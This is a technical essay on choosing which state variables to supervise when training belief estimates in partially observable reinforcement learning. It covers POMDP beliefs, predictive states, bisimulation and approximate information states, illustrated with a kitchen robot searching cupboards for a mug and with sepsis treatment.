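# Choosing Which State Variables to Supervise When the World Has No Canonical State

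## Belief targets, and why a simulator supplies them and the world does not

An artificial agent rarely sees all of the world it acts in. A household robot cannot see through a cupboard door, and a driving system cannot see what is behind a parked lorry. Such agents must estimate what they cannot see. Designers sometimes use belief supervision, which trains an agent's internal or written beliefs towards *belief targets*, the values those beliefs ought to have, usually by adding a loss or reward. A simulator can supply these targets with little extra work, because a program generates the whole world and can log every hidden fact about it. No such log exists for a real kitchen, road or hospital patient, so someone must first decide which facts make up the state. That decision determines what the training teaches and what an overseer can later check.

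### The belief state

The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as a set of states S, a set of actions, a reward function, a set of possible observations and two probability functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o on arrival in s′ after action a. A state is a description of the world at one moment that, together with future actions, fixes the probabilities of what comes next. The agent never observes the state directly, but it can use its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far, to compute a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states.

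Suppose a robot has to fetch a mug. The mug is in one of four cupboards, the robot has no idea which, and so its belief starts at 1/4 each. It opens the first cupboard and finds it empty. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\,b(s)}{P(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum updates the old belief for the effects of the action. Opening a door does not move the mug, so each cupboard stays at 1/4. The factor O weights each possible state by the probability of the observation in that state. Finding the first cupboard empty has probability 0 if the mug is in it and 1 if the mug is elsewhere. The denominator is the total probability of finding that cupboard empty, 3/4. Each closed cupboard therefore rises to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and the open one drops to 0. If the camera missed a mug one time in five, the open cupboard would instead have probability 1/16 and the other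 three 5/16 each.

Kaelbling and colleagues found that the single most probable state, such as the likeliest cupboard, is not a sufficient summary in general, because a good agent acts differently when it is lost, for example by asking for directions or looking for a landmark. The full distribution is a sufficient statistic. Once the agent has it, no further detail of the history would add information about the current state or help the agent earn more reward. This holds relative to a given S, with T and O correct. If S distinguishes only four cupboards, the belief state completely summarizes what the robot knows about cupboards but contains nothing about who owns the mug.

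### Training a belief against the log

In most interesting problems nobody can compute the belief state exactly while the agent is running, so designers train a network to approximate it. For the mug the procedure goes like this:

1. The simulator puts the mug in, say, cupboard 3, and logs that fact where the agent cannot read it.
2. The agent acts. A recurrent network, which updates a running summary at every step, compresses the history into a vector of activations.
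3. An extra output layer, the belief head, turns that vector into four probabilities.
4. A cross-entropy loss compares the probabilities with the log. With one logged answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on cupboard 3.
5. The gradient of that loss adjusts the head, and often the network beneath it, alongside the ordinary reward-driven training. Once training ends the agent runs on its history alone.

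Training on the log does not make the head overconfident, even though the log always names one cupboard and the right belief after one empty cupboard is 1/3 for each of the others. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov et al., 2019) explains why: each training episode draws the hidden fact and the history together, so the logged fact is an exact sample from the posterior given that history. Over all the episodes in which the first cupboard is empty, the mug is in cupboards 2, 3 and 4 equally often. A head that outputs 1/3 for each has an average loss of ln 3, about 1.10, while a head that outputs 0.8 for one cupboard and 0.1 for each of the other two has an average loss of about 1.61. The loss is lowest at the true posterior, provided the network is flexible enough to reach it.

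The log must be used only as a target, not as an input. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) describes how a policy can come to depend on information it will not have later if a simulator reloads a saved situation with its hidden variables intact. The policy can then perform worse when it has to work from observations. The paper's remedy is to resample the hidden variables from the belief state.

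Card games are among the clearest applications of belief targets because the deck determines which hidden variables exist and which values they can take. In Hanabi, each player sees every hand except their own, and *Learned Belief Search* (2021) trains a network to predict the player's own hand, card by card, from the game history.

Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, use a richer target than the logged state. Their simulator runs the Bayes update itself and hands over the exact belief b at each step. The agent's total loss is then

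$$\mathcal{L}^{+} = \mathcal{L} + H(b, \hat{b}),$$

where L is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and H(b, b̂) is the cross-entropy between the exact belief and the network's reconstruction b̂. This removes the noise of single logged answers. The price is that someone has to know T and O and enumerate every state, which is feasible for the 807 states of their largest classic test problem and hopeless for a furnished house.

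On Hallway-2, a maze with very noisy sensing and movement, adding the belief loss raised the agent's average return from 0.10 to 0.35, level with a strong offline planner. On three tasks in which a robot finger has to feel its way to an object, the belief-trained agent was the only one to reach perfect success on all three in simulation, and its policies then succeeded every time on a physical robot without further tuning. An agent that received the exact belief as its *input* did much worse on the finger tasks. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards, because an agent that learns from reward alone has nothing to learn from until it completes the task, while the belief loss gives a signal at every step.

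In each of these test problems, the same specification defines both the hidden state and the reward. In RockSample, for example, a rover looks for good rocks. The state is the rover's position plus a good-or-bad bit for each rock, and the main rewards are for sampling good ones. The state variables were therefore bound to be the right ones, which limits what a designer can learn from these tests. Later proposals keep this arrangement. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) suggests training a recurrent model's mean and covariance towards "simulator-derived belief targets", and *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) still needs the true state, though only for a first batch of data.

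### Beliefs that nobody supervised

Two years before Belief-Grounded Networks, Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, tested whether networks would form beliefs without belief targets. They drew on predictive state representations, which describe a situation by the predictions it supports. Using data from an agent moving at random through simulated 3D rooms, mazes and hills, they trained networks only to predict. One version predicted the next frame. Others learned to distinguish the real future observation from one picked at random, a method called contrastive predictive coding. The researchers then trained a probe, a small model that reads a variable from another model's internal activations, to recover the agent's position and orientation. They stopped the probe's gradient from flowing back into the network, so training the probe could not add that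 information to the network's activations.

The networks encoded beliefs, including uncertainty. In a toy grid where the agent saw only a five-by-five square around itself, the probe's output narrowed as the agent moved. When the top wall came into view at step 32, the output immediately narrowed to three neighbouring states.

The probes recovered essentially nothing, however, about the positions of objects that the simulator placed randomly in each episode. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects made too little difference to later observations, and built two small rooms to test this. Both contained two randomly placed objects. In one room the objects did nothing, and in the other, touching one teleported the agent back to its starting point. With teleportation, the best method's probe loss on object position fell from 0.164 to 0.086, and the network retained an object's position after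 the agent had turned away. Without it, the information was gone as soon as the object left the view. In the teleport room, the network also made the cupboard inference, using the places where the second object had not appeared to narrow down where it could be.

A robot trained only on prediction may well lose track of a mug in a cupboard when the door closes, unless the mug affects what the robot's camera will see later. Belief supervision can push the network to keep track of the mug anyway. But supervision covers only the variables someone thought to list, so it can miss regularities that prediction could pick up.

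The designer must still choose variables when beliefs are emergent, but for evaluation rather than training. Guo and colleagues needed true positions from the simulator to train their probes. A probe's score can also overstate what the network encodes. In a room where objects never changed place, the probes scored very well on object position, most likely because they had memorised the room.

A year later, Humplik and colleagues called the unsupervised learning of beliefs difficult and in general unsolved. They used labels because labels were available. They note that the researcher typically designs the tasks, so the training system already has a specification of each one.

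### Where the simulator's state comes from

That remark applies to simulators generally. The log is exact, but a programmer decided what goes in it.

Game programmers arranged even the Atari 2600's memory as it suited them, though it looks like the best candidate for a state that nobody had to choose. According to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the console's 1,024 bits of memory must hold a game's complete internal state, from the positions of things on the screen to timers and health. Programmers packed those bits into words of four or eight bits. Nguyen and colleagues argue that true-state information fails when the state is hard to interpret, and they cite Atari, where adding the console's memory to the agent's visual input did not help.

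The experiment behind the remark supports a narrower claim. Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, trained agents on three games and reported results for combining memory with the screen in two of them, where it brought no gain. In Seaquest, a submarine game, their two mixed agents had best scores of 489 and 1,700, against 1,808 for the screen alone. But an agent that saw only the memory reached 2,680 in the same game, and in Breakout a memory-only agent scored 178, against 213 for the screen alone. A network could evidently make good use of the raw bytes. Results also varied widely from one round of training to the next, and the memory was always an input, never a belief target. The Atari case does illustrate that having the complete state doesn't settle which variables to supervise. A head trained to reproduce all 1,024 bits would give a bit of some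 animation counter the same weight as a bit of the submarine's oxygen gauge.

Nguyen and colleagues reply that a belief has the same probabilistic meaning in every POMDP, so their loss does not depend on how anyone interprets the state. They are right about the loss, which is well defined for any list of states, but for the same reason it cannot be used to distinguish a good list from a bad one.

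Household simulators show more plainly that people choose the state variables. *iGibson 2.0* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) tracks physical quantities and uses thresholds to turn them into named conditions. A dusty object starts with 20 dust particles and counts as Dusty while more than half of them remain, so wiping off ten makes it clean. A door is Open once its joint has passed 5% of its range. Cooked depends on the highest temperature the food has ever reached, so a cold fish can still be Cooked. Crowd workers decided which kinds of object need which quantities. The paper gives temperature as an example of a quantity that can be left out for anything that is not food, but leaving it out would be a problem for a robot handing someone a mug of hot coffee.

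AI2-THOR, a household simulator from the research institute Ai2, divides a similar world differently. Ai2's *Actionable Properties* table lists Cup and Mug as separate object types. In Ai2's current documentation, dirtiness is either true or false, and temperature is hot, cold or room temperature. Broken is also true or false, so a cup with a chipped rim has to count as either broken or not broken. Neither simulator has a variable for ownership.

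### The same robot in a real kitchen

When the robot moves to a real kitchen with four cupboards, nothing logs where the mug is. A person could label the robot's video afterwards, but they would need a rule for what to write.

The robot opens the first cupboard and finds it empty. It opens the second and finds a chipped cup with no handle. If the rule counts this cup as the mug, the correct belief puts probability 1 on the second cupboard and the search is over. If it does not, the correct belief puts probability 1/2 on each of the two cupboards still closed. Both belief targets follow from the same history by Bayes' rule, yet no cupboard has positive probability under both. They differ because of what the word "mug" covers, so a better camera would not help.

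The difficulty with "clean" is deciding how many values it should have. A robot that only sorts crockery into cupboard and dishwasher needs two. A robot that decides how long to scrub could use ten, but then somebody would have to distinguish adjacent levels when labeling. Ownership is harder still, because it usually leaves no mark that a camera could pick up. It doesn't affect where the mug is, so the robot can fetch mugs successfully for months without representing it, and fail only when it gives a guest a mug that someone in the house minds sharing. The teleport experiment suggests that training a network only to predict would do little to make it retain such a variable.

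The designer therefore has to decide which variables to supervise, how finely to divide each one, and for what purpose. The *schema* is the explicit list of variables and their allowed values, which for an agent built on a language model may be a literal form to fill in. The choice of schema depends mostly on the purpose. If the purpose is performance, the schema needs whatever variables raise the success rate, which for fetching a mug probably means the mug's location and not much else. If the purpose is oversight, it needs the variables a person would want to check, including ones that earn the agent no reward, such as whose mug it is. If the purpose is explanation, it needs the variables that account for what the robot does, which may include one no householder would think of, such as how many doors the robot has opened since it last turned round.

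## States defined by prediction alone

A robot in a real kitchen has no log of the state, but it can log its own history. Researchers have worked out how to build states from histories alone, without assuming hidden variables. These methods include predictive state representations in machine learning and computational mechanics in physics, where researchers look for the simplest model that captures everything predictable in a stream of data. If these states could serve as belief targets, nobody would have to write a schema.

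### Grouping histories by their futures

Both fields start from the same idea. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future observations, whatever the agent does next:

$$h \sim h' \iff P(o_1 \dots o_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k, h) = P(o_1 \dots o_k \mid a_1 \dots a_k, h')$$

This must hold for every number of steps k and for all sequences of future actions and observations. Each class of equivalent histories is a *predictive state*, which physicists call a causal state.

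The robot with four cupboards has 15 predictive states if each door swings shut after the robot looks, the robot always returns to the same spot, and its camera never misses the mug. Its predictive state then depends only on which cupboards might still hold the mug, and there are 15 possible sets of such cupboards. A robot that found cupboards 1 and 2 empty is in the same state whichever it opened first. A robot that has found three cupboards empty is in the same state as one that has opened the fourth and seen the mug there, because both can predict with certainty what each door will reveal.

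A simulator's log would record where the mug is, while a predictive state can reflect only what the history reveals about its position. Predictive states are therefore an alternative to the belief state, not to the logged state. There can also be far more predictive states than the four positions in the log. If the camera misses the mug one time in five, each fruitless look in a cupboard divides the odds that the mug is there by five. Every additional fruitless look therefore changes the forecast, so the number of predictive states is infinite.

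An agent can't check every possible future to recognise such a state, but Littman, Sutton and Singh showed in *Predictive Representations of State* that a few predictions can be enough. They call a sequence of actions and observations a *test*, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions determine the predictions for all other tests. For the robot with the unreliable camera, four tests of the form "open cupboard 3, see the mug" would be enough, so four numbers can describe any of the infinitely many states.

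Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The action *float* moves the system one place left or right at random, and *reset* sends it to the right-hand end. The agent always observes 0, except that it observes 1 when it resets a system that is already at that end. Immediately after a reset, a second reset is certain to produce a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed window of recent steps can predict this exactly, because a long enough run of floats pushes the last reset out of the window. But the predictions for the tests "reset, observe 1" and "float, then reset, observe 1" are always consecutive values in that sequence, and together they identify the number of floats since the last reset. The predictive state is in effect that count, so this five-position system has infinitely many predictive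 states.

Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, put this into one infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every history, a column for every test and a probability in each cell. Two histories are in the same predictive state exactly when their rows are identical. Singh and colleagues describe the matrix as the system itself rather than a model of it, and it contains no hidden variables. If a POMDP with k states generates the matrix, its rank is at most k, so k well-chosen "core" tests are enough to calculate every other prediction as a weighted sum. The float example has rank 5, so weighted sums would require five core tests. The two tests above suffice only because the other predictions are calculated from them with a nonlinear rule.

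A system of finite rank doesn't always have a model with finitely many hidden states. Singh and colleagues cite a system of rank 3 that no such model can reproduce. So there may be no finite list of hidden states to log, even where three predictions would summarize everything.

### Why no smaller summary predicts as well

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proves that these states are the smallest sufficient statistic for prediction. The proof covers processes that an observer watches but does not act on, though the cupboard example illustrates the argument well enough.

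Histories are grouped into a class when they give the same forecasts, so the class is sufficient for prediction. Learning which history in the class occurred would not change the forecast.

The predictive states are minimal, meaning that no summary that predicts as well needs less memory, which Shalizi and Crutchfield measure as the entropy of the current state. Suppose a designer merges two classes to save memory. In one, the robot has found cupboards 1 and 4 empty, and in the other, it has found 1 and 2 empty. When it next opens cupboard 2, the probability of seeing the mug is 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the cases are equally common, the best forecast from the merged state is 1/4, and the average uncertainty about what the camera will show rises from 0.5 to 0.81 bits. Mixing different forecasts always raises the average uncertainty, so a summary that predicts as well as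 the predictive states can only subdivide them. Anyone who has such a summary can therefore work out the predictive state from it, so the summary needs at least as much memory.

They also proved that the states are unique, and in that sense canonical. Any other summary that predicts equally well with equally little memory has the same classes under different labels, except perhaps for histories that have probability zero.

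These results apply to the hardest prediction task, which is to predict futures of every length. Even this "canonical" state depends on the purpose it serves, because an agent that never looks more than ten steps ahead can merge two histories whose forecasts differ only after step ten without making its predictions worse.

### Canonical for which prediction?

The purpose matters even more when the model predicts something other than observations. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) uses computational mechanics, extended to systems with inputs, for three different predictions. The environment model groups histories that give the same forecasts of observations for every possible sequence of actions. The agent model groups histories that give the same forecasts of actions for every possible sequence of observations.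 The joint model groups histories that give the same forecasts of both together, for a particular agent running in a particular environment.

A small example shows how much these can differ. The environment is one hidden bit. The action *reset* sets the bit by a fair coin toss, and *hold* leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit that is wrong with some fixed probability, say 10%. The agent is a controller that resets and then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting again; otherwise it resets immediately.

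To predict readings under any sequence of actions, the environment model must cover arbitrarily long runs of *hold*. Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by nine. The probability is 0.9 after one such reading since the reset, 0.988 after two and 0.9986 after three, and it keeps rising with further readings of 1 but never reaches 1. Each of these probabilities gives a different forecast for the next reading (0.820, 0.890 and 0.899 for the first three), so each is a separate state, and the environment model has infinitely many states.

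The agent model has three, one for each point in the controller's routine. The joint model has five. The controller never holds more than twice in a row, so only a few of those probabilities ever come up while they still matter:

| Controller's next action | Readings since the reset | Probability that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | no longer matter | no longer matters | 0.50 |
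| First hold | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| First hold | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Second hold | 1, then 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| Second hold | 0, then 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Baltieri and colleagues then restrict the environment model to the actions that the controller would take. Any other action leads to a sink, a failure state with no way out. This restricted model has six states, the five in the table plus the sink. They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted model, which can have at most one more state than the joint model.

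The simulator would log this example as a single bit, which has two values, but none of these models has two states. A network trained on one controller's runs could predict those runs perfectly with five states and still be unable to predict what a tenth *hold* would do. This is why Baltieri and colleagues want researchers who find a state inside a trained model to ask what it is a state *of* before calling it a belief about the world.

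If a designer only wants the robot to act well, a model that predicts observations may track too much. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) start from a fixed policy, a rule that maps histories to actions, and ask what a robot has to remember to follow it. They prove that, under mild assumptions, there is a unique smallest set of internal states sufficient for this. A kitchen robot that always tries the cupboards in order and takes the mug when it sees it only has to remember which door comes next. The 15 predictive states also cover searches that this robot will never make.

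Grouping histories by their next action alone is usually too crude, because the robot must also update its state. In an example from Sakcak and colleagues, a robot starts in an unknown cell of a four-cell, S-shaped space, and its only sensor detects arrival in the last cell. It moves right, then up, then right again, and stops when the sensor fires. The minimal system has separate states for the two moves to the right, because the robot must go up if the sensor doesn't fire after the first, whereas the sensor always fires after the second. A robot with several tasks needs states fine enough for all of its policies, so a new task can change what counts as minimal.

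### Why these states rarely serve as labels

A person or a program must be able to write down a belief target for a particular moment. Predictive states are identified only by what Shalizi and Crutchfield call an index. An annotator watching the kitchen video cannot tell whether the robot is in state 4,017, and an overseer who reads "state 4,017" learns nothing about the mug. Shalizi and Crutchfield also allow for a continuum of states, "or something stranger still", so there may be no finite list to number.

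Some tests, such as "open cupboard 3, see the mug", read like questions a person could answer, but most sets of core tests would mean nothing to a householder. Core tests are not unique, because any large enough set of linearly independent columns can serve. Even the mug test depends on someone having already sorted millions of possible camera images into those that show the mug and those that don't. Without that sorting, two histories are equivalent only if they lead to the same forecasts for every pixel, including shadows and dust.

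So choosing sensors is an indirect way of choosing variables. Shalizi and Moore make this argument about physics in *What Is a Macrostate?*, where a macrostate is a coarse description of a system, such as the pressure and temperature of a gas. Observers choose what to measure, and the system's dynamics then determine the predictive states, so different measurements produce different predictive states. In the kitchen, adding a microphone could make ownership part of the predictive states, because the robot might hear a complaint when it hands a guest the wrong mug. If the robot can no longer hand mugs to guests, ownership may drop out again.

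Estimating the states from data is a separate problem. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume exact probabilities for sequences of every length and leave a theory of estimation error to future work. Shalizi and Moore point to algorithms that converge on the right states under mild statistical assumptions, given enough data. A robot seldom has enough. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 action sequences five steps long. The robot can try only one of them from any given moment, and in a real kitchen it can never return to exactly the same history to try another. Littman and colleagues also left learning from data as an open question, partly because the outcomes an agent records depend on how it behaved.

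### A standard for a named list

Predictive states are more useful for checking a schema than for replacing one. Shalizi and Moore compare the present values of named variables with the predictive states derived from those variables' history. Sometimes the two match. For example, for the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium, knowing their past values does not improve a forecast made from their present values.

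The named list of variables is often too coarse. A ferromagnet's response depends on past magnetic fields as well as the present one, so a list containing only the present field is incomplete, and adding the magnetization fixes this. A list can also be too fine. The rod-shaped molecules in a nematic liquid crystal behave the same way when flipped end to end, so a variable that distinguishes the two directions records a difference that has no effect. The same list can be too coarse in some respects and too fine in others.

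By the same comparison, a schema for the mug with the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and "unknown" is too coarse, because "unknown" merges 11 of the 15 predictive states and doesn't record which cupboards the robot has ruled out.

This kind of check doesn't require enumerating the predictive states. If adding the history improves forecasts of the next observation made from the current observation, the action and the values in the schema, the schema is missing something. The size of the improvement is the prediction deficit.

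Shalizi and Moore show that an incomplete list of variables generally has a very large number of smallest possible completions, all of which supply the same amount of missing information. The deficit therefore doesn't determine which variable to add. The choice depends on practical matters such as what an experimenter can measure and, for a schema, presumably also on what a person can understand.

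The check also tests a schema only for its usefulness in prediction, so including a variable that matters only to an overseer does not count in the schema's favor.

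## How finely to divide the world

Comparing a schema with predictive states can show that it is too coarse or too fine, but a designer must also decide which distinctions to drop. *Coarse-graining* uses a map φ to merge many detailed states into one value of a simpler variable. Whenever φ(s) = φ(s′), anything that uses only the schema must treat s and s′ alike. For example, a kitchen schema might map "at the front of cupboard A" and "at the back of cupboard B" to the single value "stored away". Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out several conditions under which such a merge does no harm, using different definitions of harm.

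### Merges that lose nothing

The strictest of the usual conditions is *bisimulation*. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, for a problem in which the agent sees the full state, s and s′ may share a class only if, for every action a and every class C,

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a),$$

where P(C | s, a) is the total probability that action a leads from s to any of the states in C. Every action must earn the same immediate reward from both states, and must have the same probability of leading into each class. Which state within the class comes next doesn't matter. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dishes in it, where a bisimulation can group situations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the wallpaper.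 The idea grew out of Kemeny and Snell's work of 1960 on merging the states of a random process so that the simple state alone still fixes the probabilities of the next simple state.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) place bisimulation at the top of a hierarchy of five conditions in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. They summarize the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. They consider two standard ways of finding a policy. Planning computes one from a known model, while Q-learning uses experience to estimate each action's value, which is the total reward to expect after taking it.

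| Merged states must share | Planning on merged states | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and transitions between classes (bisimulation) | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Estimates may never settle, but the policy they imply is optimal |
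| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

Each condition is looser than the one above it, so it permits more merging. In an example from Walsh and colleagues, an agent on a grid has a position (X and Y), a color and a counter. It can change the color, for a penalty that depends on the current color, or advance the counter, for a fixed penalty. Neither action helps it. Preserving the value of every action under the best policy requires X, Y and the color, because the color affects the penalty for changing it. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y. Preserving the best action alone requires only X, but a planner that uses only X then finds a bad policy, because the value of a position also depends on Y and the planner can't distinguish good destinations from poor ones.

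The looser conditions are also harder to apply. Merging states by their optimal values requires knowing those values, which means solving the task before writing the schema.

### Two cupboards under one name

Suppose the mug is equally likely to be in cupboard A, which is tidy, or cupboard B, which is deep and crowded. The robot has a single search routine that looks through both. The routine finds the mug with probability 0.9 if it is in A and 0.1 if it is in B. The schema has only one value, "stored away", for both cupboards.

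The first search succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If it fails, the mug is probably in B, since Bayes' rule gives A a probability of (0.5 × 0.1)/0.5 = 0.1. The next search therefore succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. After a second failure, the probability of success drops to 0.11, and it keeps falling towards 0.1 with further failures.

The mug is "stored away" the whole time, so a belief head trained on this schema correctly gives that value probability 1 before every search. Yet the forecast probability of finding the mug on the next search falls from 0.5 to 0.18 after one failed search. The forecast depends on the search history, which the merged variable does not record. Bisimulation would have prevented this merge, because a search finds the mug with probability 0.9 if it is in one cupboard and 0.1 if it is in the other.

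A planner that uses 0.5 as the success rate of every search predicts an average of two searches. The true average is about 5.6, because a mug in B takes ten on average. If finding the mug earns a reward of 1 and each search carries a penalty of 0.3, the robot should give up after one failed search, but this planner would keep it searching until it finds the mug.

The merge also makes the kitchen appear to change when only the robot's behavior has changed. If the robot in the training data always gave up after one failure, the success rate for "search when stored away" is 0.5. If it always tried a second time, the rate is about 0.39, from an average of 0.59 successes in 1.5 searches.

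A designer could repair the schema by splitting "stored away" into "in cupboard A" and "in cupboard B". Adding a count of failed searches would work just as well for forecasting, since the count determines the probability that the mug is in A, and it would require no video labeling. But a householder would probably prefer to read "probably in cupboard B" than a count. The count would also no longer be enough if engineers gave the robot separate actions for searching each cupboard.

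### Merges that cost a little

Rules that merge only exactly equivalent states seldom apply outside toy problems. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that such rules merge nothing when no two situations are exactly alike. The practical question is how much an agent loses when it merges states that are only similar.

*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) answers this for agents that see only their history. A summary of the history is an *information state* if, given the next action, it predicts the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. Unlike a predictive state, it doesn't have to predict observations. In one of the paper's examples, a machine's wear is visible only when someone inspects it. The machine's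 condition after the last inspection and the time since then form an information state, so the operator doesn't have to maintain a probability for every level of wear. In the kitchen, the count of failed searches is also an information state.

An *approximate* information state may get the expected reward wrong by up to ε and the forecast of its own next value wrong by up to δ. One way to measure δ is to add up the absolute errors in the forecast probabilities. Working backwards from the end of the task, each step adds its reward error, plus δ times half the spread in the values of the possible next states. If the total is α, a policy planned with the summary falls at most 2α short of the best possible one, because the plan may overrate the chosen policy by α and underrate the best one by α. For merged states in a task with no fixed end, where a reward one step later counts γ times as much,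 the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,\mathrm{span}(r)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where span(r) is the gap between the largest and smallest rewards. This improves on the earlier bound from Abel and colleagues by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

The guarantee weakens quickly as the agent looks further ahead. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is no reward error, and δ = 0.01 (half a percentage point of probability in the wrong place). With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.9 out of a maximum total reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is at most 99 out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. The "stored away" merge, which forecasts 0.5 for every search, has a δ of 0.8, so even at γ = 0.9 the bound is far larger than any total reward the robot could earn. A small bound is enough to show that a merge is safe, but safe merges can also have large bounds. Because ε and δ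 are worst cases over all histories, one rare situation can make the bound large for a merge that nearly always works.

### Distinctions that earn no reward

A designer who cares only about performance can merge states that share the best action and its value, at least approximately. No looser condition in the hierarchy guarantees optimal planning.

By the same reasoning, a designer can discard information that people care about. Subramanian and colleagues describe a problem whose state has two components, where neither the rewards nor the future of the first component depends on the second. The first component alone is then an information state. In the kitchen, the first could be the mug's location and the second its owner. Dropping the owner gives ε = 0 and δ = 0, so the theorem correctly implies no loss of reward, even when the guest gets somebody's favorite mug.

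*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends the hierarchy from states to histories. It shows that if a summary of the history is updated step by step and is sufficient to predict rewards and observations, it can also predict its own next value. It also shows that a summary that predicts rewards and its own next value is enough to determine optimal action values. In general, neither converse holds. An agent that learns from reward alone therefore does not need to represent most of what it observes.

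A summary can predict itself perfectly and still be useless. For example, a schema whose only value is "kitchen" always predicts its own next value correctly. Preventing this collapse requires another constraint, and all these conditions use the reward or a value derived from it.

The mathematics of bisimulation works for any quantity in place of reward, so a designer can require merged states to agree on the answers to an overseer's questions as well as on reward. These questions might include whose mug it is or whether the hob is hot. If the schema must record whether the hob is hot, the condition on transitions means that it must also record how long ago someone switched the hob off, because that affects when it will be cool. Each question an overseer adds can therefore require several more variables.

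Merging states that share a best action is the least suitable approach for oversight. A robot might stop in front of an oven because the door is hot or because a child is standing there. A person checking the robot would want to know which, but stopping is the best action in both cases, so the two states can be merged. If stopping also has the same value in both, even the stricter condition that requires equal values allows the merge.

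An overseer may also want to use old records to estimate how a new policy would perform before anyone runs it. The conditions for merging states are different for this purpose. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) notes that researchers had hardly explored merging states for evaluation, despite the large literature on merging them to learn policies.

### Acting on a merged variable

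A merged variable can also cause problems when someone changes it rather than just measuring it. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) give a hypothetical example about cholesterol in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol combines HDL, which helps prevent heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each is either low or high, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. At a medium total, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is high and 0.1 if HDL is high.

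A doctor who brings a patient's total cholesterol to medium could therefore produce either risk, depending on which component changed. In the example, the rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the treatment might help a great deal or do serious harm. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is about 0.61. That is the right forecast for such a person if nobody intervenes and nothing else is known, but it matches neither of the risks the treatment could produce.

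A randomized trial might not reveal the problem. Researchers would measure a single effect for whichever drug they used, and the result wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines consider answers that acknowledge the ambiguity, such as reporting the whole range of effects or "can't tell". They list twelve questions about which variables in the example affect which others. They can answer six from the data if every manipulation is unambiguous, but only two once they allow for ambiguity.

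In a variant of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whichever component is high, so setting the total to medium has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease, whose probability is 0.2 with low HDL and 0.9 with high HDL. Merging states can therefore be harmless for one outcome while leaving the effect on another ambiguous. Interchange interventions replace part of a network's internal activity with activity from another run. Researchers who use them to set a robot's belief to "stored away" face the same ambiguity, because the replacement may carry a belief about cupboard A or about cupboard B.

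### Dividing a patient: sepsis treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, vasopressors, which raise it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of hospital patients with septic shock die, and the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a proof-of-concept system from Imperial College London that learned from intensive-care records to recommend doses. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, sorted the measurements from each step into clusters of similar patients, and treated each cluster as a state.

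Other researchers mostly kept the four-hour step. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists thirteen studies, including the AI Clinician. Ten used only four-hour steps, two used only one-hour steps, and one used both.

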